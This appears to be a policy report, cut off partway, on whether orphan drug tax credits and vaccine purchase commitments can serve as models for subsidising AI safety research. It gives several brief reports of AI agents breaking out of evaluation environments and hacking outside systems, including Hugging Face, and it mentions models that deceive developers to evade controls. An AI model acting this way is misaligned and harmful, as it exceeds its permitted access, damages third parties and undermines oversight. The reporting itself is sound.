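# Where pharmaceutical research incentives fail as models for AI safety subsidies

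## How drug incentives work and who wants to copy them for AI safety

Governments and charities have several ways of paying drug companies to work on diseases the companies would otherwise neglect. Two have become models for other fields. The orphan drug credit is a US tax credit that covers part of the cost of testing drugs for rare diseases in humans. An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, or to top up its price, if it meets a set specification. Since 2025, two legal scholars, an advocacy group and at least one participant in debates about AI safety philanthropy have proposed paying for AI safety research in similar ways.

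AI safety research aims to reduce the harm AI systems cause through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Most of the proposed money would go to frontier developers, the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 SMU Law Review article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, estimates that developers invest tens to hundreds of times more in capabilities (what a model can do) than in safety. On this view, safety research is like a drug for a rare disease because it is valuable to the public but a poor use of the company's own money.

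### Why companies neglect some drugs

A drug company counts on later sales to pay for its research, so it tends to pass over diseases whose patients cannot bring in enough money, sometimes because there are too few of them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Orphan Drug Act* (2024), manufacturers historically paid little attention to rare diseases because development was expensive and they could not earn the money back from so few patients. Over 7,000 rare diseases affect more than 30 million people in the United States, and most of these diseases have no treatment, according to *Medical products for rare diseases and conditions* from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that decides which drugs may go on sale.

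In other cases there are many patients, but they are poor. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) cites a 2007 World Health Organization estimate that the pneumococcus bacterium, which causes severe pneumonia, was killing more than 700,000 children under five a year in developing countries. A vaccine for those children would have earned very little revenue, even with tens of millions of users.

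The three economists add two reasons that are particular to vaccines. People who skip the vaccine benefit without paying when their neighbours take it, because the disease spreads less. Buyers also have a strong incentive to press for a low price once a vaccine exists. By then the company has already spent money on research and factories that it cannot recover by walking away, so it may accept a price that barely covers the cost of making the next dose. A company that expects this builds less capacity or never starts. Economists call this a hold-up problem. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) builds a formal model around it, in which a donor bargains on behalf of a poor country with a supplier that has already invested.

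### Push and pull incentives

A funder can change these sums with push or pull incentives. Push incentives are payments towards the cost of research, usually grants or tax credits, that are due whether or not the research succeeds. Pull incentives, usually prizes or purchase guarantees, are due only when somebody delivers a specified result.

Push and pull incentives differ in who carries the risk and what the funder has to know. With a push incentive, the funder shares the loss when a project fails, so it has to judge beforehand which projects deserve money, usually knowing less about them than the company does. A pull incentive leaves the risk with the company, and the funder doesn't have to choose between projects. But the funder has to describe what it wants to buy, perhaps years ahead and in enough detail to bind both sides. If it describes the wrong thing, it still has to pay a company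 that delivers it. Kremer and colleagues present pull funding as a supplement to direct research support, and the US law on rare diseases combines the two.

### The orphan drug credit, step by step

Congress created the credit in 1983, alongside the Orphan Drug Act. A company first asks the FDA to designate its drug as an orphan drug, which it can do at any time before approval. The FDA grants the request if the drug is for a rare disease. The law counts a disease as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States, or if the manufacturer has no reasonable expectation of recovering its research and development costs. The tax provision at first contained only the cost-recovery test. Congress rewrote the definition in 1986, according to the amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Clinical testing expenses for certain drugs for rare diseases or conditions*. An official can check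 the number of patients far more easily than a company's forecast of its own sales.

The FDA can grant orphan designation without finding that the drug works. The FDA's *Designating an Orphan Product* describes designation as separate from approval, and drugs for rare diseases go through the same scientific review as any other drug.

The company then runs its trials. The credit covers only testing in people that takes place after the date of designation and before the date of approval, according to form instructions from the IRS (2006), the US tax authority. Laboratory work and human trials run before designation do not count, although The Tax Adviser notes that both may earn the general research credit, which is open to firms in any industry. The OMB's *Tax credit for orphan drug research*, an entry in the White House budget office's list of federal programmes, describes the eligible costs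 as those of clinical testing that the FDA requires. The tax authority can therefore rely on a boundary that the FDA already enforces for its own reasons.

At the end of the tax year the company adds up its qualifying costs and claims 25 percent of them against its tax bill. If it spent $40 million on qualifying trials, the credit is worth $10 million, even if the trials show that the drug is useless. For tax years beginning before 2018 the rate was 50 percent, and the same spending would have earned a $20 million credit. Brennan (2017), in *Senate, House Agree to Cut Orphan Drug Research Credit in Half*, reported the deal that lowered the rate. Congress originally gave the credit an expiry date, extended it several times, let it lapse from the start of 1995 to the middle of 1996, and removed the expiry date only in 1997.

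The credit is a push incentive, but it comes with a pull incentive. A designated drug that wins approval generally gets seven years of market exclusivity, during which the FDA may not approve the same drug from a competitor for the same disease. A company whose drug fails gets no exclusivity. Designation also makes the company eligible for research grants and exempts it from the fee the FDA charges for reviewing an application.

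Since 1983 the FDA has approved more than 500 orphan drugs, and they made up just under half of its drug approvals between 2017 and 2021, by the Congressional Research Service's count. These figures reflect the whole bundle of incentives, so they can't show how much the tax credit did on its own or how many of the drugs would have reached the market without it. Only 4 to 6 percent of rare diseases have an approved drug. The incentives moved companies towards rare diseases, but particularly towards the more lucrative ones. Cancer drugs accounted for 30 percent of the designation applications that a government audit classified for 2008 to 2017, and 100 of the 491 new orphan drugs approved between 1990 and 2022 were for common diseases as well as rare ones.

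### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment, step by step

Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed the advance market commitment in 2004 with diseases such as malaria in mind, for which companies would have had to start research more or less from scratch. The pilot had an easier target, pneumococcal vaccines. One for the strains common in rich countries already existed, and others for the strains common in poor countries were in late-stage trials. Kremer and colleagues, who sat on the expert group that helped design the pilot, call this a technologically close target. The main difficulty with such a target is getting companies to build enough factory capacity, rather than getting research started.

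In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to a vaccine scheme supervised by Gavi, the international vaccine alliance. Gavi then published a target product profile, which listed the minimum standards a vaccine had to meet to qualify, down to its packaging. An Independent Assessment Committee decided whether each vaccine met the profile. According to Gavi's *How it works*, a manufacturer whose vaccine passed had to commit to supplying a share of a target of 200 million doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose.

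In return, the manufacturer received a matching share of the $1.5 billion. GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year in the first round, or 15 percent of 200 million, so each secured 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. They received the money as a top-up on early sales. The MSF Access Campaign (2020), the arm of Médecins Sans Frontières that works on drug prices, describes an extra $3.50 per dose on the first 21 percent of doses, bringing their price to $7. After that, the manufacturer had to keep supplying doses at $3.50 or less.

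The pilot tied each supplier's share of the fund to how many doses it promised to supply, so donors were paying for capacity. Kremer and colleagues show that if donors had simply offered a bonus on every dose, a single supplier could have built a small factory and collected the whole fund slowly, since a bigger factory would only have brought in the same money sooner.

By 2016 the vaccine was in use in 60 of the 73 eligible countries, with more than 160 million doses distributed a year. Kremer and colleagues report that more than 150 million children have been immunised and an estimated 700,000 lives saved. At the initial prices, the vaccine cost about $83 per year of healthy life gained, which is very cheap by public health standards. A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019. The following June it agreed to supply ten million doses a year for ten years at $2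 each, according to an announcement reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower income countries* (2020). Serum had also received substantial push funding, so its entry can't be credited to pull funding alone.

It is less certain how much of this the commitment caused, and Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a valid counterfactual. They compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi was paying for over roughly the same years without an advance commitment. In the countries Gavi supports, coverage caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. Kremer and colleagues estimate that 67 million fewer infants would have received it had it spread at the rotavirus vaccine's slower pace. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two vaccines can differ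 in many ways besides how donors pay for them. It also concerns the speed of manufacture and distribution. Late-stage trials were under way before the pledge, so the pilot is weak evidence that a purchase guarantee can lead to a product that nobody yet knows how to make.

The price was also disputed. The MSF Access Campaign argued that the designers knew too little about manufacturing costs and that a ceiling below $3.50 might still have attracted the companies. The economists partly agree. Since both firms stayed when the price fell to $2.90, they think at least one would probably have joined for less. But they defend erring on the high side because people die if a negotiation fails, whereas overpaying only loses money. In one of their calculations, $3.50 is the better offer even if there was only a 4 percent chance that the firms would refuse $2, though they note that this figure is sensitive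 to what donors would have done with the savings.

### Why AI safety may also be undersupplied

Frontier developers have paying customers, and those customers often want safe products. The case for a subsidy rests on two other ideas from economics.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide to create it. Suppose a developer releases a model that helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. Safety work that would have prevented the attack costs the developer money and mainly benefits strangers, so a developer guided by profit will do too little of it. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel build their argument on this externality, saying that developers keep the rewards of powerful AI while the public carries the gravest risks.

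How far this holds depends on the kind of harm. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies running customer chatbots. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. The supplier suffers no direct damage, but a safer model is worth more to the agencies, so it can recover some of its safety spending through the fee it negotiates with them. Because it recovers only part, it may invest too little. The agencies, by contrast, generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits, because each is trying to outdo the others. The market therefore rewards some investment in safety, but Tsoy's model covers only everyday errors. For catastrophes, the gap between the companies' losses and society's is presumably wider,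 since most victims would not be customers of any company in the supply chain. Competition may make matters worse in those cases. Three political economists, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, model firms racing towards more powerful AI and find that competition may push them to favour speed over safety (UChicago News, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*).

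The other idea is the spillover, the benefit one firm's research gives to others who did not pay for it. A developer might spend years working out how to detect deception by examining a model's internal workings. Once it publishes the method, its rivals can use it for free. A developer that expects to pay the whole cost for a fraction of the benefit may reasonably wait for somebody else to do the research first.

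*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) narrows this argument by pointing out that much safety research consists of small improvements to established techniques. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers have refined this technique extensively without a subsidy, and it is central to the products they sell. The shortfall is more likely in exploratory work, where the costs come early, the results are uncertain and the findings spread easily. Public grants are the standard remedy, though the paper also suggests compulsory insurance, which could make developers pool research costs through a common insurer.

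Economists usually recommend a subsidy for a spillover, while the textbook answer to a harm that falls on outsiders is a corrective tax equal to that harm. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue more generally that AI's externalities differ and that a tax instrument has to match the particular harm. A company that neglects a rare disease is not harming anyone by making drugs for common ones, so the choice between a subsidy and a tax never arose for the orphan drug credit. It does arise for the AI proposals, which differ in their approach to it.

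### Proposals for a safety research credit

In March 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed a tax credit in a two-page memo, *AI Security Tax Incentive*. The credit would equal 25 percent of qualifying research spending, the same rate as the current orphan drug credit, although the group did not present its plan as a copy of that credit. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on safety and security research than it did the previous year, publish its findings (with redactions where disclosure would be dangerous), and maintain a public safety policy covering such things as how it assesses risks and what it does when something goes wrong.

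The memo lists eight qualifying fields, including alignment (getting AI systems to act in line with human values), protection against attackers, bias, data privacy and how people and AI work together. The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit and could consult technical agencies on definitions. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's longer explanation, Haykel gives the example of an imaginary developer called Matrix that earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel takes a quarter of that spending, $10 million, and describes it as income on which Matrix would pay no tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, this exemption would save Matrix $2.1 million, while a credit like the one in the orphan drug law would save it the full $10 million. Haykel also applies the 25 percent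 rate to all $40 million, not just to the increase over the previous year, so the baseline rule affects only whether a developer qualifies. A developer that had spent $39 million the previous year would receive as much as one that had spent nothing. For developers that make losses and owe no tax, Haykel suggests a credit that the government pays out in cash or that the developer can sell.

The group wanted the proposal included in the budget reconciliation package then before Congress. According to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025), Republican lawmakers had virtually no appetite for new rules and would be more receptive to a financial incentive. There is no sign that the proposal became law, and in spring 2026 advocates were still asking policymakers to create a safety credit.

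The academic version is more ambitious and borrows openly from drug policy. In the 2025 first draft of *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future*, Eyal and Arbel combined four mechanisms: rewards for safety research, tax credits for people and businesses that buy safe AI products, escalating tax penalties for developers that break safety standards, and public AI safety research funded by those penalties. They modeled the first on the orphan drug credit. Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron who reviewed the draft, reports that they concede a significant difference between the two fields, because safety research has no settled measures like the clear regulatory endpoints for drugs, which are results that a regulator accepts as proof that a drug works.

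The two scholars answer that waiting for perfect measurement would itself favour capabilities. They would start with broad categories of spending that an auditor can verify, such as alignment research and testing against attacks, and refine them as the field matures. They also acknowledge that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge claims about AI, that companies may lobby for weak standards, and that some could move abroad to escape the penalties.

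The article published in the SMU Law Review in 2026 has three mechanisms, one fewer than the draft. It keeps the research credit and the consumer incentives, and the third mechanism is a plan to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the proceeds on public safety work. The escalating penalties are no longer a separate mechanism. In the meantime, the White House had announced that AI development was a race that America must win, and the published article is written for that political climate. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel now argue that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making capabilities research unprofitable. The plan therefore relies more on the subsidy and less on the corrective tax, which makes it depend more heavily on the drug analogy than the draft did.

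Arbel's essay *Catalytic Regulation* (April 2026) relies most heavily on the analogy. Arbel calls the Orphan Drug Act a blueprint for AI, argues that the act's tax credit redirected spending by firms that already had plenty of money, and wants the same for AI. To illustrate the need, both Arbel and Americans for Responsible Innovation cite OpenAI, which in 2023 promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on controlling highly capable AI. According to Arbel, the team got 1 to 2 percent, and OpenAI dissolved it within a year.

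Arbel says the most serious objection to the scheme is that safety research is hard to tell from capabilities research. This invites relabelling, which means reporting ordinary spending under a subsidised heading without changing the work. He replies that the claims would be checked by audits and by attestation bodies, independent organisations that certify safety work or safe systems. He also thinks it would be irrational for developers to risk their reputations over a modest subsidy, since they already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities. In April 2026 the credit was still a proposal.

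### Proposals for prizes and purchase guarantees

Arbel's essay also proposes measures that resemble the pull side of drug policy. A business that subscribed to a certified AI service might get a tax credit of, say, 10 percent on its usage, modelled on the credits that have steered buyers towards efficient appliances. Developers that led on safety would get priority in government purchasing. The precedent is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that used federal buying power to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. A presidential medal would add prestige.

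Arbel proposes using patents to address the spillover problem. A developer that invented a safety technique would have to license it to everyone on fair terms and at a modest royalty. Of all the proposals, this comes closest to the exclusivity that an orphan drug earns on approval, but it is much weaker because a drug company with exclusivity can keep its competitors out.

Another proposal, written in 2026 for private donors, argues that Anthropic's stock market listing could release far more money for AI safety than the field's few dozen grantmakers can carefully hand out. Pull incentives would let donors spend on a large scale without choosing recipients one by one. The plan includes a prize of $100 million or more, ongoing bounties of $50,000 to $500,000 for specific technical results, and an advance market commitment for safety infrastructure. Under that commitment, if a company built,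 say, an auditing tool that met a published specification, donors would top up the price paid by the first developers to use it.

The donor plan closely follows the structure of the pneumococcal scheme, but it leaves a large gap by not naming a prize target. It requires only that the target be hard to reach and easy to recognise once reached, whereas Gavi had a written product profile before any manufacturer signed. The plan had no sponsor when it appeared.

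### What the drug schemes depend on

In both drug schemes, payment depends on a decision by someone other than the recipient. The period in which trial costs qualify begins with the FDA's designation and ends with its approval. For the pneumococcal vaccine, a committee had to agree that the product met the required profile. It is unclear whether anyone could make such a decision about AI safety research, and when. The drug decisions also have some value to patients because they rest on tests that are at least roughly connected to better health. An AI subsidy would need a measure that is similarly connected to preventing harm.

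The orphan drug credit also assumes that a company can separate the subsidised costs from its other spending. This is easier for a human trial, which has its own dates, participants and records. It is less clear that an AI developer can separate the engineers and computers that make a model safer from those that make it more capable. Even if it could, it would still be uncertain how much new research the credit funds, because a credit also pays for trials or safety tests that the company would have run anyway.

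A credit of a few million dollars can decide whether a small drug company runs a trial, but it may not influence an AI company that spends billions on computing. Frontier developers also build the systems whose dangers the research is meant to reduce, whereas drug companies did not cause the diseases they are trying to cure. It is therefore unclear whether paying developers for safety work lowers the total risk, because some of the money could support the activity that creates the risk.

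## Drug approval as the trigger for payment, and its absence in AI

A US drug company needs the FDA's permission to test a new drug on people, and again to sell it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation. The regulator makes a firm run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step. Each decision has a date, and drug incentives start, stop or pay on those dates. No US statute requires similar approval for frontier AI models. Developers largely decide for themselves when a model has had enough testing and when to release it, so there is no obvious event to trigger a subsidy.

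### One drug, from the laboratory to the market

Payment depends closely on when the regulator acts. Suppose a company is developing a drug for a disease that affects 20,000 Americans. It spends $5 million on human trials before it obtains orphan designation and $40 million afterwards.

| Date | Event | Effect on the incentives |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | The company tests the molecule on animals. | None. Laboratory work earns no orphan drug credit. |
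| March 2019 | The FDA lets human trials begin. The company spends $5 million on a Phase I trial, which looks for basic toxicity in healthy volunteers. | None yet. |
| January 2020 | The FDA designates the drug as an orphan drug. The company spends $40 million on Phase II and III trials, which examine safety and effectiveness in patients. | The credit starts. It comes to $10 million over the next few years. |
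| April 2024 | The company submits its dossier of trial results and manufacturing data. | The company pays no review fee and may get a faster review. |
| December 2024 | The FDA approves the drug. | The credit stops. Seven years of market exclusivity start. |
| 2025 | The company begins follow-up trials that the FDA has ordered. | None. The credit does not cover trials after approval. |
| December 2031 | Exclusivity ends. | The FDA may approve the same drug from a competitor. |

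The company's credit would have been $1.25 million larger if it had obtained designation before its first human trial. If the Phase III trial had failed, the company would have kept the credit but received no exclusivity. The tax authority would not have had to judge the drug in either case.

The FDA requires the trials, so the credit refunds part of a cost that the government imposes. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main expense of drug regulation is the experiments run before the decision, and that firms test more than they otherwise would because the regulator sets a higher bar than they would set themselves. Federal law does not require frontier AI developers to run a comparable set of tests. An AI credit would therefore have to give them a reason to run the tests as well as help pay for them.

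### Rewards that cost no cash

Exclusivity can be worth far more to a company than the credit, and the Treasury doesn't pay for it directly. The company can charge more while it has no direct competitor, and patients and their insurers pay the difference. The value of the reward also depends on demand, since seven years without competition are worth little if nobody wants the drug. A government can offer exclusivity only because nobody may sell a new drug without its approval.

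Priority review depends on the same control. The FDA aims to decide on a priority application in about six months instead of the usual ten, and a few extra months of sales can be worth a lot of money. Under a program Congress created, a company that wins approval for a drug against certain neglected diseases can receive a voucher for priority review of a different drug, and may sell it. In 2015 AbbVie paid $350 million for a voucher that United Therapeutics had earned with a treatment for a childhood cancer. Nobody would pay for faster review if companies could sell their drugs without approval.

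A US developer can release a model without a licence, so the government cannot offer faster review or refuse rivals' applications as a reward. It could still grant exclusivity through patents, which do not depend on approval, but the compulsory licensing that Arbel proposes would remove most of that exclusivity. Arbel also proposes priority in government contracts, which is probably the nearest available substitute for these drug rewards. Its value depends on how much the government buys, whereas drug exclusivity covers the whole US market.

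### What drug approval takes for granted

Carpenter and Ezell ask whether an approval system could work for frontier AI, and set out the conditions that make one workable for drugs. A payment trigger can tolerate more mistakes than an approval system, because a wrong payment wastes money while a wrong approval may allow a dangerous product to be released. Someone still has to identify what the developer tested, confirm that the test took place and date the result.

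The FDA regulates a molecule that stays the same from the first trial to the pharmacy, so the experiences of thousands of patients are all evidence about the same product. A frontier model is less stable, because its developer can train it further and other businesses can connect it to tools or build it into software that lets it carry out longer tasks. Carpenter and Ezell note that such changes can alter the risks, and that it is hard to say which of them create a new product. If a developer earned a payment for a model that passed its tests in March, an official would have to decide whether the pass also covered the altered version in use by April. Legislators could settle part of this by definition, as they did for drugs when they created the legal category "investigational new drug."

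Models can also do harm before anyone would apply to release them. A failed drug can sit on a shelf with little danger to the public, but a thief can copy an unreleased model, and its developer may already be using it internally. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform outside the evaluation, according to an August 2026 investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. A payment that depended on approval for release would do little to encourage care at this earlier stage.

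Drug regulators also know most of the kinds of harm to look for. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, and can measure it, estimate its probability and predict what follows from it. According to Carpenter and Ezell, people can describe some AI harms but cannot estimate their probability, and there may be other harms that nobody has thought of. They compare red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour, to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a steep enough fall in house prices. So even if each available test measured safety well, an official could not be sure that a model that passed them all had been tested for the right harms.

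A drug trial is hard to hide because the company needs the FDA's permission to start, and hospitals, outside statisticians and professional bodies all take part. An AI developer can run its tests on its own computers and may not write all of them up. A regulator might see the original model but not a modified one, or only some of the tests. But drug regulators also lose sight of testing once they no longer hold something the company wants. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the follow-up trials that companies had promised for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments. This suggests that drug companies complete their earlier trials largely because they need the results to get onto the market. A subsidy could provide some of the same leverage if the government paid only developers that handed over complete results.

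The development of a new medicine is visible too, because doctors prescribe it and insurers decide whether to cover it. Large AI training runs need so much computing power that data centre owners could detect them, though detection becomes less reliable as developers find ways to train strong models with less. Secrecy is a serious problem for a regulator that wants to stop dangerous projects, but it matters less for a subsidy, since a company has to say what it has built to get the money.

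Frontier AI best meets the last condition, a manageable number of firms. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and some already have staff who document catastrophic risks. Cheaper training could bring in many smaller organisations, and companies often deploy models that others built. But for now, a subsidy office could identify every likely applicant.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the greatest obstacles to an FDA for AI are enforcing the rules and the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. A voluntary payment largely avoids the enforcement problem, but a government that pays for a result still needs indicators to tell whether it has been achieved.

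### Official milestones in December 2026

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023. Congress has not created them. The closest thing the United States has to a pre-release check is the review of certain frontier models under the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes this review as voluntary. The government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14.

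Developers may have less choice than "voluntary" implies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Either way, the day a developer hands over its model is an official date. A tax credit could count costs from that day, much as the orphan drug credit counts them from designation.

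The review would be harder to use in place of approval. Paying for a good result would require a decision that others can rely on, but the order provides for classified benchmarking, which outsiders could not check. The reviewers' independence is also in question. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. If a body like this decided which companies got paid, a company in political favour might find the test easier to pass.

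OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. It sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development (Gan, 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*).

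The White House published the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

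Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but paying a company for hiring one would be like paying a drug company for signing a contract with a clinic. The internal standards are also a poor trigger if each company writes its own. A finished audit against a common standard would be a much more useful trigger, but the accord does not yet require one.

Three proposals in Congress would go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, which is the closest equivalent to drug approval in any of the American texts. It would also create a queue, so the government could offer faster review as a reward, though hurrying the review of a potentially dangerous model might defeat the purpose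 of reviewing it.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test models before internal use and before release, so the first official test would come early enough to cover risks inside the company. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

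Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version, which Trahan has since revised, applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have had to register and undergo an independent audit every year. A yearly audit may suit a tax credit better than approval, because companies claim credits annually and keep changing their models.

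Other proposals would let the government stop a dangerous model without requiring it to approve safe ones. In September senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic circulated a narrower bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Under that draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

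Under a power to block, officials issue a decision only when something appears to have gone wrong, so a careful developer might never receive one to show the tax authority. Such a developer might also never have a "critical safety incident" as defined in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that their definition includes cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. A government could take back a subsidy after such an incident, but the absence of incidents is weak evidence that a developer has earned the subsidy.

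Of these examples, the European Union has the strongest powers in force, and they too work mostly by intervention. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, after both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

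Developers don't need the European Commission's approval to release a model in Europe, but the EU's AI Act has a rough counterpart to orphan designation. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for "systemic risk", which the law ties mainly to the amount of computing used in training. A European credit could count costs from the date of that notice. The Act has no later approval to determine when to stop counting costs or when to pay a reward for success.

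So a government could already use official dates to start the period for a push incentive, but it could not yet tie a pull incentive to an official finding that a frontier model is safe enough, because none of these American or European rules routinely produces such a finding. Of the proposals, the MONITOR and SAFE bills come closest to changing that.

### Whether AI could acquire its own milestones

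Supporters of the drug model can reply that drug regulators did not start with these milestones either. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the US government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but not block new ones. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and in 1962 Congress required proof that drugs work. Carpenter and Ezell stress that each step depended on advances in pharmacology and statistics as well as on crises that made legislators act. They think experiment and experience might overcome the obstacles in AI, and suggest that lighter rules, such as registration and reporting, could help regulators learn what a later approval system would need.

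This is a good reason to think that AI could acquire an approval event, but a weaker reason to copy the orphan drug credit now. When Congress created that credit in 1983, the FDA had been reviewing drugs before sale for more than four decades, so the tax authority could rely on a working system. An AI credit would come before the system it needed. Congress could pass a licensing law much faster than it built up the FDA's powers, but the law alone would not supply the tests. Carpenter and Ezell also see a danger in learning slowly, since the most severe harms might arrive before the regulator is ready.

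*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a possible form of staged approval for AI, with one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its system to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. In the second, it uses anything it has learned to decide whether to release the system fully or withdraw it. The chance that a test on *m* users yields information is (*m*/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that guarantees information and α determines how quickly the chance rises with the size of the test. If κ is one million and α is one half, a test on 250,000 users has a 50 percent chance of yielding information.

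The developer in the model is more optimistic than society about harm to outsiders. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the system is worth $9 to each user after subtracting the harm users expect to themselves. The developer expects $4 of harm to outsiders per user, while society expects $12. The developer will release the system to everyone at once, although society would rather test it first or keep it off the market.

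Taxing the harm is difficult because the regulator cannot observe how much harm the developer expects. If the tax is due only after the damage, an optimistic developer expects to owe little and does not change its plans enough. A tax based on expected harm can produce the right decision about full release but may lead to too much testing beforehand. Guerreiro and colleagues show that staged permission solves the problem in their model. The regulator either approves release or orders a test of a given size, then uses the test result to decide whether to allow full deployment or withdraw the system. They cite pilot schemes for self-driving cars and the more than 50 financial regulators that let firms try new products on limited groups of customers.

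The second decision in this scheme would be a natural payment trigger, since it has a date and rests on evidence. But the model deals with permission and includes no subsidy for safety research. It also assumes that a release in the first period is reversible and that a large enough test will be informative. Those assumptions are reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad financial advice, but much less secure for an AI model that somebody steals during the test or for a harm that no tester thought to look for.

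A tax credit on spending doesn't depend on approval. The orphan drug credit, for example, covers spending on drugs that are never approved. Under the plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a developer could claim the credit at the end of the tax year without waiting for a regulator to judge a model.

This reply is correct about the payment, since the US could introduce such a credit without creating an FDA for AI. But someone else would have to do the work that the FDA does for the orphan drug credit, including deciding which tests count. Arbel would give part of this work to attestation bodies, which would need standards of their own.

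The FDA also uses the results of subsidised trials to decide whether a drug can be sold. If a trial shows that a drug is dangerous or useless, the company will normally fail to get approval, so the subsidy benefits the public even when the drug fails, by helping to keep it off the market. Without a similar rule for AI, a developer could claim the subsidy for testing a model, find a serious danger and release the model anyway.

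## Measuring patient benefit and measuring AI safety

When the FDA decides whether to approve a drug, it usually has an estimate of how much better patients do with the drug than without it. For AI safety research, the equivalent would be an estimate of how much harm the research prevents, but nobody yet knows how to produce one for the most serious harms. Drug regulators often accept weaker evidence than the textbook ideal, though, so it is fairer to compare AI safety evidence with what regulators actually use.

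### How a trial turns benefit into a number

Suppose a company wants to show that a cancer drug extends life. It randomly assigns 500 patients to the drug and 500 to a control group that gets the usual treatment. Before the trial starts, the company writes down its primary endpoint, the measurement that will decide whether the trial has succeeded, which in this case is the share of patients still alive after two years. After two years, 300 patients in the drug group (60 percent) and 250 in the control group (50 percent) are alive. The estimated benefit is ten percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 16 points.

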